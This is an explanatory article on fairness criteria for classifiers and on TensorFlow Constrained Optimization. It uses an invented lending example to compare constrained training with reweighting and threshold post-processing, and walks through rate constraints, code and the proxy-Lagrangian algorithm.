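# Constrained optimisation for fair classifiers: TensorFlow Constrained Optimization compared with reweighting and post-processing

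## What does it mean to make a classifier fair, and at which stages can one intervene?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning concerned with how automated decisions affect different groups of people. Much of the work deals with classifiers, models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from the known facts of a case, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers normally train a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, regardless of who is affected by them. The mistakes can therefore be concentrated in one group, so that its creditworthy members are denied loans far more often than creditworthy people elsewhere.

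TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO) is an open-source Google library for making classifiers fairer during training. Zaldivar (2020), in *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*, announced it on behalf of the team that built it. A developer using TFCO trains a model to make few errors and sets explicit limits on chosen rates, such as how often the model turns down good borrowers in each group. Reweighting and post-processing are older and simpler. Reweighting gives the training examples unequal weights before training starts. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and moves the cut-offs at which its output becomes a yes.

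### A score, a threshold and 200 loan applicants

Most classifiers compute a score, a single number that summarises the evidence about a case, and output yes if the score is above a threshold and no if it is below. A score is calibrated if you can read it as a probability, so that 60% of loan applicants who score 0.6 repay. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an applicant are equally bad, the best threshold for a calibrated score is 0.5, because it gives the fewest errors. The textbook chapter *Classification* sets out the general result.

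The table below describes an invented lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups, sorted by score and by whether they would repay a loan.

| Score | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 18 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 63 | 37 | 37 | 63 |

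The score is calibrated in both groups, meaning that the share of applicants who repay matches the score in every row. For example, nine in ten applicants at 0.9 repay, whether they belong to A or B. This assumption is fairly realistic. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often produces scores that are roughly calibrated within each group, provided the model can detect group membership from its inputs. A standard model trained on US census data to predict income was roughly calibrated for the three largest racial groups. The groups differ in their base rate, the share who would repay, which is 63% in A and 37% in B.

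At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves everyone in the top two rows, 70 people in A and 30 in B. It lends to 22 people who default and refuses 22 who would have repaid, so it gets 44 of 200 cases wrong, an error rate of 22%. No other single threshold does better. Lending to the 0.4 row as well would add 16 repayers and 24 defaulters, which would raise the errors from 44 to 52. Refusing the 0.6 row would also raise them to 52, because it would avoid 16 defaulters but lose 24 repayers.

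Real lenders lose more on a default than they earn on a good loan. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* uses a profit of $300 and a loss of $700, which puts the break-even point at a 70% chance of repayment. The invented lender weights both kinds of error equally, so that the rise in total error can measure how much accuracy any fairness correction sacrifices.

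### Rates and the criteria built on them

A rate is the share of examples in a set for which some event occurs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive, which here is the share of repayers who get a loan. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that it labels positive, which here is the share of defaulters who get a loan.

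| At a threshold of 0.5 | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 70/100 = 70% | 30/100 = 30% | 40 points |
| TPR | 57/63 = 90.5% | 21/37 = 56.8% | 33.7 points |
| FPR | 13/37 = 35.1% | 9/63 = 14.3% | 20.8 points |
| Errors | 19 | 25 | 6 errors |

Islam, Fariha and colleagues catalogued 34 notions of fairness in *Through the Data Management Lens*. Most work on constrained training and its alternatives uses three of them, each of which requires groups to have equal values in one or two rows of the table above. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions; equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates; and equalised odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the last two in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In their loan example, equal opportunity means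 that people who pay back their loans should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

The invented lender fails all three by a wide margin. Researchers often treat a gap in approval rates of under 10 percentage points as acceptable, and the lender's gap is 40. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact; group B's approval rate is 43% of group A's. The four-fifths rule is only a benchmark here because US lending law does not adopt it, as Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*.

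Yet the lender applies the same rule to everyone. The rule is group-blind, meaning that it decides without access to the applicant's group, and the scores are calibrated in both groups. The gap arises because B's repayers are harder to recognise. Of B's 37 repayers, 16 are in the two lower rows, among many more defaulters, compared with only 6 of A's 63. A gap can arise even when the base rates are equal. Wattenberg and colleagues simulated two groups that were equally likely to repay but had different score distributions, and the most profitable shared threshold still put the repayers of one group at a disadvantage.

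The pattern turns up in real data too. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found that, under a single race-blind cut-off, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. The tutorial *Fairness-Aware Classification* works through a case from criminal justice. It uses data that the news organisation ProPublica collected on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A simple new model trained on those data, without race as an input and with a threshold of 0.5, had nearly the same accuracy for black and white defendants, 66% and 64%. Its FPR was 27.5% for black defendants and 15.1% for white ones. (In this setting a "positive" is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who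 defaults. The switch causes a good deal of confusion.)

Leaving race out of the model did not prevent the disparity, as one would generally expect, because other inputs can stand in for the missing one. For example, occupation can reveal gender in many societies. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a chapter from the same online course as the COMPAS tutorial, adds that several inputs, each only slightly informative about a person's group, may together predict it accurately. Removing everything correlated with the group would also discard information about repayment.

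Choosing a criterion is harder. Demographic parity is usually criticised for ignoring who repays. A lender could satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. A lender with perfect foresight would violate it, because it would approve 63% of A and 37% of B. Perfect foresight does satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds, which is much of the case Hardt and colleagues made for them. But these two criteria depend entirely on the recorded outcome, so if the record reflects past injustice, equal error rates measured against it mean little. When base rates differ, the most accurate predictor also generally has unequal error rates, and equalising them makes it worse for some groups than it could be. *Classification* responds that requiring equal error rates at least shows who bears the burden of mistakes, and that measuring those rates may push decision makers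 to collect better data.

None of these criteria can identify the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two imaginary populations. In one, the most accurate score relies partly on a trait such as the language spoken at home, which is correlated with group membership but gives no other information about repayment. In the other, it relies on wealth, which directly affects repayment. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but the joint statistics of group, outcome and score are identical, so comparing rates cannot distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a gap as a reason to investigate, and would not count its absence as proof of fairness.

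### Why one cannot have all of them

When groups have different base rates, the criteria usually conflict. The approval rate in a group with base rate p is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the lender achieves equalised odds, TPR and FPR are the same in A and B, so the approval rates differ by (0.63 − 0.37) × (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means repayers are no more likely than defaulters to get a loan.

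A similar clash involves precision, the share of positive predictions that turn out right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the identity

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

to show that groups with different base rates cannot share the same precision, TPR and FPR unless prediction is perfect. If the invented lender somehow gave A and B the same precision and the same TPR, A's FPR would have to be about 2.9 times B's. This was the heart of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected to its unequal error rates and its makers replied that its precision was equal, and with reoffending rates of 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones in the data, the tool could not have satisfied both sides. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for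 scores: calibration within each group is incompatible with equal average scores among the positives and among the negatives, except under perfect prediction or equal base rates.

Some pairs of fairness criteria are compatible. A classifier can satisfy both equal opportunity and equal precision, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, but its false positive rates will then differ between groups.

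How much this matters in practice depends on how exact the equality has to be. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners usually accept approximate parity. They found, through analysis and experiments on five real datasets, that a small tolerance allows many models with nearly equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates, even when base rates differ moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that approximate fairness also requires the data to be close to one of the two special cases, but how close depends on the tolerance.

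In the loan example, consider a classifier whose TPR exceeds its FPR by 40 points in both groups, slightly less than the 0.5 threshold achieves in B. Under exact equalised odds, its approval rates would differ by 10.4 points. Allowing B's TPR and FPR to be 5.2 points above A's would reduce the approval gap to 5.2 points as well. So a lender who accepts gaps of about 5 points could come near demographic parity and equalised odds at once. A lender who insists on 1 point would need a classifier whose TPR exceeds its FPR by less than 8 points, which is barely better than the lottery. With a base-rate difference this large, I think the conflict matters in practice, though it isn't absolute.

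### Before, during or after training

Researchers group the remedies by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting, which gives some examples more influence than others. During training, constrained training minimises error subject to explicit limits, as TFCO does. Post-processing changes the finished model's decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found 341 publications on such methods, of which 212 intervened during training, 123 before it and 56 after it, with some counted more than once. The boundaries between these stages are not sharp. For example, *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* places resampling the data somewhere between pre-processing and constrained training.

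Reweighting and constrained training both require retraining the model, which, as Narla observes, an organisation that buys its predictions from a vendor often cannot do. Adjusting thresholds works on any model that returns a score, but the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision. According to *Classification*, training the model to satisfy the fairness criterion can give the best accuracy because the whole model adapts to it, but adjusting thresholds afterwards is also nearly optimal if the original score is already close to the best possible.

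The hypothetical lender starts with a TPR gap of 33.7 percentage points and an error rate of 22%. How much does each approach change that gap, how many errors does it add, and how reliably does the result hold?

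## How does TFCO state a fairness goal?

A lender that wants to narrow its 33.7-point gap with TFCO must first decide how large a gap it can accept and write that limit as an inequality. If the limit is 5 percentage points, group A's TPR may exceed group B's by at most 0.05. This is a rate constraint, a general form that Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) set out in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. Most of them worked at Google, and the library grew out of their research.

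### The formula

For any set of examples D, let p⁺(D) be the share that the classifier labels positive and p⁻(D) the share that it labels negative. A rate constraint limits a weighted sum of these shares over chosen sets D₁ to D_K:

α₁p⁺(D₁) + β₁p⁻(D₁) + … + α_K p⁺(D_K) + β_K p⁻(D_K) ≤ κ

The user chooses the sets, the weights α and β, which must not be negative, and the limit κ. The ban on negative weights costs nothing, because p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1. The lender's limit is p⁺(repayers in A) − p⁺(repayers in B) ≤ 0.05, and replacing the subtracted term gives

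p⁺(repayers in A) + p⁻(repayers in B) ≤ 1.05.

At the 0.5 threshold, the left side is 0.905 + 0.432 = 1.337, so the constraint violation, the amount by which the lender exceeds its limit, is 0.287. The lender meets its limit when the violation is zero or less.

Different goals are expressed mostly by choosing different sets. Choosing only repayers, for example, turns p⁺ into a TPR. The table shows five fairness goals as Cotter and colleagues write them, with the invented lender's current figures.

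| Goal | Constraint for every group k | Lender at a threshold of 0.5 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | p⁺(k) = p⁺(everyone) | 70%, 30%; everyone 50% |
| Equal opportunity | p⁺(repayers in k) = p⁺(all repayers) | 90.5%, 56.8%; all repayers 78% |
| Equalised odds | As for equal opportunity, and p⁺(defaulters in k) = p⁺(all defaulters) | As above, and 35.1%, 14.3%; all defaulters 22% |
| Minimum accuracy | Accuracy in k ≥ a chosen level | 81%, 75% |
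| Not worse off | Accuracy in k ≥ the existing model's accuracy in k | Depends on the existing model |

Accuracy fits the formula because every error is either refusing someone who would repay or approving someone who would default. In group B, where 37% would repay, the error rate is 0.37 × p⁻(repayers in B) + 0.63 × p⁺(defaulters in B). A minimum accuracy of 75% limits this sum to 0.25, which the lender's current rule meets exactly.

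Cotter and colleagues took the first three goals from the literature and added the last two from problems they had met in practice. The "not worse off" goal applies when a new model replaces an old one. Their example is a new driving test that judges illiterate people more accurately than the written test did. The goal requires the new test to be at least as accurate as the old one for teenagers and senior citizens.

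Demographic parity alone doesn't depend on who repaid, so a lender could apply it to people whose outcome it never observed, including all the applicants it turned down.

### Small choices in the formula

TFCO handles inequalities, so a user who wants one of the equalities in the table has to impose an upper and a lower limit. Cotter and colleagues advise leaving a margin between the two limits to make training easier. The loan example shows why exact equality is too strict. With 63 repayers in A and 37 in B, a single fixed set of decisions can equalise the two TPRs exactly only by approving every repayer or none, because 63 and 37 have no common factor greater than 1.

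The lender's limit also works in only one direction, so B's TPR could exceed A's by any amount. To limit that gap too, the lender would need a second constraint with the groups swapped.

The size of the gap allowed between groups also depends on what the lender compares each group with. The table compares each group with everyone, whereas the lender's limit compares A with B directly. Since A supplies 63 of the 100 repayers, the overall TPR is 0.63 times A's plus 0.37 times B's. Requiring B to be within 5 points of the overall TPR would thus allow it to be up to 7.9 points behind A.

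Changing the denominators in a rate constraint can completely change what it requires. In this notation, the four-fifths rule is 0.8 × p⁺(A) − p⁺(B) ≤ 0. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) give a version that divides both sides by the size of the whole dataset, and note that it forces the classifier to make at least 80% of its positive predictions on the minority. The invented lender would have to make at least four loans to B for every loan to A. Both versions are valid rate constraints and look similar, so it is worth testing a constraint with real numbers before using it.

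### The loan constraint in code

A TFCO user writes these inequalities in code almost unchanged. In the code below, `predictions` is a function that returns the model's output for each applicant. TFCO treats outputs above zero as a yes, so the lender would subtract 0.5 from its score. `repaid` holds the recorded outcomes, and `in_a` and `in_b` mark each group's members.

```python
import tensorflow_constrained_optimization as tfco

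everyone = tfco.rate_context(predictions, labels=lambda: repaid)
group_a = everyone.subset(lambda: in_a)
group_b = everyone.subset(lambda: in_b)

gap = tfco.true_positive_rate(group_a) - tfco.true_positive_rate(group_b)
problem = tfco.RateMinimizationProblem(
    tfco.error_rate(everyone), [gap <= 0.05])
```

The user first creates a context, an object that holds predictions and their labels. `subset` narrows it to one group. Functions such as `true_positive_rate` and `error_rate` turn a context into a rate, and the user can add, subtract and multiply rates with Python's ordinary operators. A comparison such as `<=` turns the result into a constraint. `RateMinimizationProblem` combines the rate to minimise with a list of constraints of any length.

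To switch to demographic parity, the lender would replace `true_positive_rate` with `positive_prediction_rate`. For equalised odds, it would add constraints on the false positive rates. For "not worse off", the lender needs only the old model's error rates. If that model is the benchmark, the constraints are `tfco.error_rate(group_a) <= 0.19` and `tfco.error_rate(group_b) <= 0.25`. Group membership enters the code only through `subset`. The lender needs to know group membership for the training data, but the model doesn't have to use it as an input.

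Keeping each of ten groups within 5 points of every other would require 90 comparisons. Google Research's guide to the code, *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)* (2019), describes how to do this with one constraint. `upper_bound` and `lower_bound` each turn a list of rates into a single rate that bounds them all, and the constraint limits the difference between the two bounds. TFCO adds the extra variables this requires. It also creates smooth substitutes, called proxy constraints, to use in training, because a count of yes-or-no decisions has no useful gradient.

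The guide includes a small test on 1,000 simulated examples, 200 of them deliberately mislabelled. Without a constraint, a linear model reached a TPR of 80.2%. With the TPR constrained to at least 90%, it reached 89.98%, a violation of 0.0002, and the average training loss rose from 0.61 to 0.68. These results show little beyond the fact that the interface works, because they were measured on the training data for an easy problem with one constraint.

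Rates for small groups are hard to estimate during training, which usually works through the data in small random batches. A batch may contain only one or two members of a rare group, or none, so the estimated rate varies widely between batches and training becomes very slow. Google Research therefore warns users to take "great caution" with `subset` and suggests building a separate dataset for each rare group. Because each rate has its own context, the constraints and the objective can use different data. Zaldivar describes a model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages, where only 1.3% of comments mention a term related to sexuality and a large share of those are toxic. An unconstrained model learned to treat the topic as a sign of toxicity. The TFCO team limited the false positive rates for comments on four sensitive topics, measured those rates on a rebalanced dataset, and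 used the original data to minimise errors. The false positive rates fell considerably, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Why set a limit and not a penalty?

Instead of using constraints, a developer could add a penalty to the training objective, such as the TPR gap multiplied by a fixed weight. This is easier to program and needs no special library. Cotter and colleagues' main objection is that the developer has to find the right weight for every penalty, and the weights interact, especially when the goals concern different datasets. A constraint, such as a TPR of at least 80% in India, means the same thing however many other constraints there are, and it is easy to check afterwards whether the model meets it.

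The loan example shows that a weight can be an awkward way to control the gap in TPR. Suppose the model can treat the two groups differently, and training minimises the number of errors plus w for every percentage point by which A's TPR exceeds B's. Approving B's 0.4 row means approving 12 repayers and 18 defaulters, which raises B's TPR by 32.4 points and adds 6 errors, or 0.185 errors per point. If w is below 0.185, the penalty has no effect and the gap stays at 33.7 points. Just above 0.185, training approves the row and the gap drops to 1.3 points. Above 0.21, training also refuses A's 0.6 row, and the gap becomes 17.8 points in B's favour. No weight reliably gives a gap of 10 points, for example, and only the narrow range between 0.185 and 0.21 meets the 5-point limit without overshooting badly.

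*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a purely mathematical example of the same failure. The goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. The penalty method instead minimises cos x + c sin x, and the minimum is always at an end of the range. A weight c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. When the objective and constraints are all convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), a correct weight exists, although it is rarely known in advance. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem.

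Searching for a penalty weight also takes time. Ramirez and colleagues wanted a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero, and they needed seven full training runs to find a weight that came within one percentage point of that target. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, but a method that adjusts the weight during training hit it under a wide range of settings.

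Reweighting groups of examples is close to what TFCO does. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) observe in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* that fixed penalties amount to this common practice, and that constrained training also uses weights. The main difference is that with fixed penalties the user chooses the weights, whereas in constrained training the user chooses limits and training sets the weights, in the form of Lagrange multipliers, to meet them.

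Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make developers more accountable. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the fairness requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that raising a limit from 0.05 to 0.10 relaxes it. This is probably the best reason for a regulated lender to prefer limits, since an auditor can compare a stated limit with the measured gap.

Cotter and colleagues base their statement that practitioners find constraints easier on their own experience, and they report no study of users. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also helped write a library for constrained training, but they accept that penalties may suit a soft preference better than constraints do, and that a model can meet a constraint on the training data and fail it on new data. A lender that has no particular size of gap in mind, and just wants a smaller one if it can get it without giving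 up much else, has less reason to set a limit.

### Limits that conflict or cannot be met

Adding more limits doesn't change what an existing limit means, but it may make that limit much harder, or impossible, to meet. Zaldivar explains that the TFCO team deliberately avoided a fixed list of fairness goals and let users combine rates as they wished. Users therefore have to notice when a combination makes no sense.

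Suppose the lender keeps its 5-point limit and adds a "not worse off" constraint, with the current rule as the benchmark. Because the scores are calibrated, the current rule already makes the fewest errors possible in each group, so any change that narrows the gap adds errors in A or in B. Only the current rule, with its 33.7-point gap, leaves neither group worse off. No rule can meet both constraints unless the lender finds better information about its applicants.

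A single minimum can also be impossible to meet. With these scores, the lender can reach at most 75% accuracy in group B, so it cannot meet a minimum of 80%. Constraints can also be used to list particularly embarrassing mistakes and require the model to get those cases right. Goh and colleagues recommend "extreme care" with this use, since such a list can make the whole problem unsolvable.

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds never fail in this way, because a lender can always satisfy them by giving everyone the same answer, but they can lead to a solution that is nearly as useless. In Zaldivar's illustration, the best linear model that equalised both the TPRs and the FPRs of two groups approved most of the people who would default. A more flexible model might have done better. Zaldivar considers it safer to set an absolute minimum for each group than to require equality,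 which can make results worse for the better-served groups.

### From research code to an unmaintained library

Fairness was only one of the purposes behind TFCO. Goh and colleagues introduced dataset constraints for linear classifiers in 2016, and were at least as interested in everyday engineering problems such as churn, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one. They tested the constraints on a Google system that decides whether to show users part of an interface, and reduced churn without losing accuracy.

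Their fairness experiment used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, with a limit on the ratio between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. They compared it with an earlier method by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the difference between the two groups' average scores. At any given ratio, the new method was much more accurate. It was also easier to control, because its limit closely tracked the ratio that the model achieved on new data, while the older method's setting had no clear interpretation.

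The 2016 algorithm was slow and worked poorly with more than a handful of constraints. By 2018 Cotter and colleagues had renamed the idea "rate constraints" and found a way to train neural networks with them. The code for the experiments by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan was part of TensorFlow 1.10, in a collection of add-on modules called "contrib". This code lacked the convenient functions shown above, so in TensorFlow's published example the user writes a 90% limit on the TPR by hand, then a second, smooth version of it for training.

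TensorFlow's developers were phasing out contrib, so the library moved to its own repository, which Google Research created in January 2019. Zaldivar announced the library publicly on 21 February 2020. A tutorial from the same month (TensorFlow, 2020) shows how to install the library directly from that repository and use it to make a model fairer across age groups.

Development of Google Research's *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)* stopped soon afterwards, and the last code change dates from 9 July 2021. Its activity record lists 134 changes by six contributors, 103 of them by one person, and none in the most recent year it covers. Thirteen reported issues remain open, and people download the packaged version about 180 times a month. As of March 2025, Google Research had not marked the repository as archived, the usual sign on GitHub that a project is over, but Gallego-Posada,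 Ramirez and colleagues (2025) write in *Cooper* that TFCO "is not actively maintained". They built Cooper, which borrows heavily from TFCO's design, because machine learning researchers had largely moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch.

For a new project, TFCO is more useful as a reference design than as software. Google Research wrote it for TensorFlow 1.14 and later, but nobody has adapted it to the versions released since mid-2021, so a new user may well need to install an old version of TensorFlow. Its way of stating the problem is still in use. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, expresses demographic parity and equalised odds as rate constraints, and develops a method for enforcing them while protecting the privacy of the people in the training data.

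## How does TFCO train a model on constraints that have no gradient?

The lender can write its limit in one line of code, but gradient descent, the method that trains most models, cannot use that line directly. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Such small steps usually leave a TPR unchanged. If an applicant's score rises from 0.41 to 0.42, a lender with a threshold of 0.5 still refuses the loan, so the number of approvals stays the same and the gradient is zero. The number changes only when a score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. In *Two-Player Games*, the paper behind TFCO's main algorithm, Cotter and colleagues avoid this problem by treating training as a game.

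### Errors plus a price on violations

Let g₀(θ) be the error rate of a model with parameters θ, and let g₁(θ) to g_m(θ) be its violations of the m constraints. The Lagrangian adds them up, with a price on each violation:

L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λ_m g_m(θ)

The Lagrange multipliers λ cannot be negative. Training alternates between two update rules, called "players". One adjusts θ to minimise L, and the other adjusts λ to maximise it. The second player raises the multiplier on any constraint that the model violates and lowers the multiplier on any that it satisfies by a margin.

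A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing its own choice alone. The model in such a pair meets every constraint, because otherwise the second player could gain by raising the penalty on a violated constraint. No other model that meets the constraints has a lower error. When the objective and the constraints are all convex, an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, a result that goes back to John von Neumann in 1928. Neural networks and counts of yes-or-no decisions are not convex, so this result does not cover them.

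### Why the lender's model never settles

Even the loan example has no equilibrium. Suppose the model can decide separately for each row of each group, and the first player minimises L exactly in every round. The violation is the TPR gap minus 0.05. The model's best response then depends on the multiplier as follows.

| Multiplier | Decisions that minimise L | TPR gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
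| Below 0.0925 | Current rule | 33.7 points | 22% |
| 0.0925 to 0.105 | Also approve B's 0.4 row | 1.3 points | 25% |
| 0.105 to 0.28 | Also refuse A's 0.6 row | 17.8 points in B's favour | 27% |

The choice of model changes at the same points as under a fixed penalty. A penalty of 0.185 errors per percentage point, among 200 applicants, is equivalent to a multiplier of 0.0925, where the first two models tie. At that point, the second player gains by raising the multiplier if the first player picks the current rule, and by lowering it if the first player picks the other model.

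The multiplier starts at zero and changes by 0.01 times the violation after each round. The current rule exceeds the limit by 0.287, so the multiplier rises by about 0.003 a round and passes 0.0925 at the 33rd update. The model then approves B's 0.4 row, which brings the gap to 3.7 points below the limit, and the multiplier starts to fall by about 0.0004 a round. Seven rounds later it is below 0.0925 and the model refuses the row again. This cycle repeats indefinitely, with one round of the current rule for every seven or eight of the other model. A smaller step would slow the rise but would not stop the oscillation. A lender that keeps the last model gets a gap of either 33.7 or 1.3 points, depending on when it stops training.

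The same thing can happen without any counting. Cotter and colleagues give an example in which the possible models form a rectangle, the objective is smooth and concave, and three linear constraints enclose a triangle within the rectangle. Whatever the Lagrange multipliers are, L is lowest at one of the rectangle's corners. Every corner lies outside the triangle, so the second player always has a reason to change the multipliers.

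Real training runs can oscillate too. In the longer companion paper, Cotter and colleagues trained a small neural network on the COMPAS data with four equal-opportunity limits, and its error and violations swung up and down. In one version of the experiment, the last model violated its limits by up to 12.8 points on the training data, compared with 11.5 points for a network trained without limits.

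### A smooth stand-in for one player only

The usual way to train on a function with no slope is to replace it with a similar one that has a slope. TFCO uses the hinge by default. Let f be the model's output for an applicant, who is approved if f is above zero. Each applicant adds 0 or 1 to the count of approvals, and the hinge replaces that number with max(0, 1 + f). For the count of refusals, it uses max(0, 1 − f). Each hinge value is at least as large as the number it replaces, and gradient descent can lower it gradually.

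Using the hinge everywhere makes the problem solvable but also changes it. In its rearranged form, the lender's constraint limits a sum of two rates to 1.05. With the scores minus 0.5 as outputs, that sum is 1.337 when the rates are counted and 2.232 when the hinge replaces the counts. A model that gave every applicant the same output would have no gap and so would meet the limit, but its hinge sum would be at least 2. The second player would therefore keep raising the penalty.

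Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the first player needs the stand-in. To adjust θ, the program needs the slope of each constraint. To adjust the prices, it needs only each constraint's current value, which it can get by counting. They therefore give the two players different payoffs and call the pair of functions the proxy-Lagrangian:

- The model player minimises λ₁g₀(θ) + λ₂g̃₁(θ) + … + λ_{m+1}g̃_m(θ).
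- The multiplier player maximises λ₂g₁(θ) + … + λ_{m+1}g_m(θ).

Here g̃ᵢ is the proxy constraint, a smooth upper bound on the true constraint gᵢ. The λs are now weights that add up to 1, and λ₁ is the weight on the error. With a single constraint, the old multiplier corresponds to λ₂/λ₁, so a multiplier of 0.0925 means a weight of 8.5% on the constraint and 91.5% on the error.

The second payoff omits the weight λ₁, so the multiplier player gains nothing by putting weight on the error. It gains by shifting weight to the constraints while the model violates them, and back to the error once the model meets them all comfortably. A high λ₁ therefore indicates that the model in that round met the constraints.

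The error rate is also a count, so TFCO uses the hinge loss in its place throughout. According to Google Research's guide, the default settings minimise the average hinge loss while keeping the true rates within their limits. Users can replace the hinge in any rate with another smooth function. The two players can also use separate datasets, which is meant to help the constraints hold on new data.

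### One round of training

The program keeps a square table M with m + 1 rows and columns, one for the error and one for each constraint. All entries start out equal, and every column adds up to 1. Each round then has six steps:

1. Compute the weights λ from M. They are the weights that M leaves unchanged, so that Mλ = λ.
2. Draw a small random batch of examples and compute the gradient of the model player's payoff, using the proxies.
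3. Count the true violations.
4. Move θ a small step against the gradient.
5. Multiply the entry in row i and column j of M by exp(η × vᵢ × λⱼ), where η is a step size and vᵢ is the violation that belongs to row i, with zero for the error's row. Then rescale each column so that it adds up to 1 again.
6. Every so often, save a copy of the model.

With one constraint, M has two rows and two columns, and the weights start at 50% each. Suppose the model in the first round makes the same decisions as the lender's current rule, and η is 1. The entries in the limit's row grow by a factor of exp(0.287 × 0.5) = 1.154, and rescaling brings the weight on the limit to 53.6%. In the next round, the model player puts slightly more weight on the gap and slightly less on errors.

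The program uses the table M instead of a simpler list of weights in order to control swap regret. In game theory, regret is the amount a player could have gained, in hindsight over all the rounds, by following some other simple policy. External regret compares the player's record with the best single choice repeated in every round. Swap regret compares it with a larger set of policies, such as "whenever you put weight on the error, put it on the first constraint instead". Each column of M governs the weight that would otherwise go to one option, so the program can learn every such swap separately.

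The final product is a stochastic classifier, which draws one of the saved models at random for each decision, with probability proportional to that model's λ₁. If this mixture violated some constraint by a wide margin, the multiplier player would have gained a lot by moving all the weight it ever put on the error to that constraint. Low swap regret rules this out, so the mixture cannot violate any constraint by much.

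### What the theorem promises

Let ε_θ be the model player's average external regret per round, ε_λ the multiplier player's average swap regret, and λ̄₁ the average weight on the error. Cotter and colleagues prove two bounds on the mixture:

- Its expected violation of each true constraint is at most ε_λ/λ̄₁.
- Its expected error exceeds that of the best model that meets all the *proxy* constraints by at most (ε_θ + ε_λ)/λ̄₁.

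Under the conditions discussed below, both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. The multiplier player's regret also grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of constraints. If both regrets are small and some model satisfies every proxy constraint with a margin, λ̄₁ cannot fall close to zero.

The mixture nearly meets the real limits, but the theorem compares its error only with models that meet the stricter hinge version of those limits. Cotter and colleagues concede that this guarantee is no better than the one they would get by using the hinge for both players. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on the model. In the loan example, a model that can set its output row by row could make the decisions with a 1.3-point gap and still meet the hinge version, by giving the approved applicants in A outputs barely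 above zero and those in B outputs of 1. A linear model is much less able to adjust its outputs this way.

Cotter and colleagues expected the true counts to help more in practice than the theorem suggests. They tested this with linear models on the US census income data. The TPRs of women, men, Black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall TPR. The table gives results on test data for the two groups that fell short of this threshold without constraints.

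| Training method | Error rate | Women's TPR, relative to overall | Black people's TPR, relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hinge for the model player only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Training overshot the limits and lost 1.3 points of accuracy when both players used the hinge. When the multiplier player used true counts instead, training came within a point of the limits and lost no accuracy.

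The companion paper compared the approaches on seven datasets, four of them from Google products, with more mixed results. On the training data, true counts mostly gave better solutions. On COMPAS, for example, the mixtures met the limits almost exactly either way, but their error was 31.3% with true counts and 37.1% with the hinge for both players. On test data, the hinge sometimes gave more errors but smaller violations, and Cotter and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. They still advise against using the hinge for both players, because it is hardly any simpler and its test results were generally worse.

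### What lapses with ordinary gradient descent

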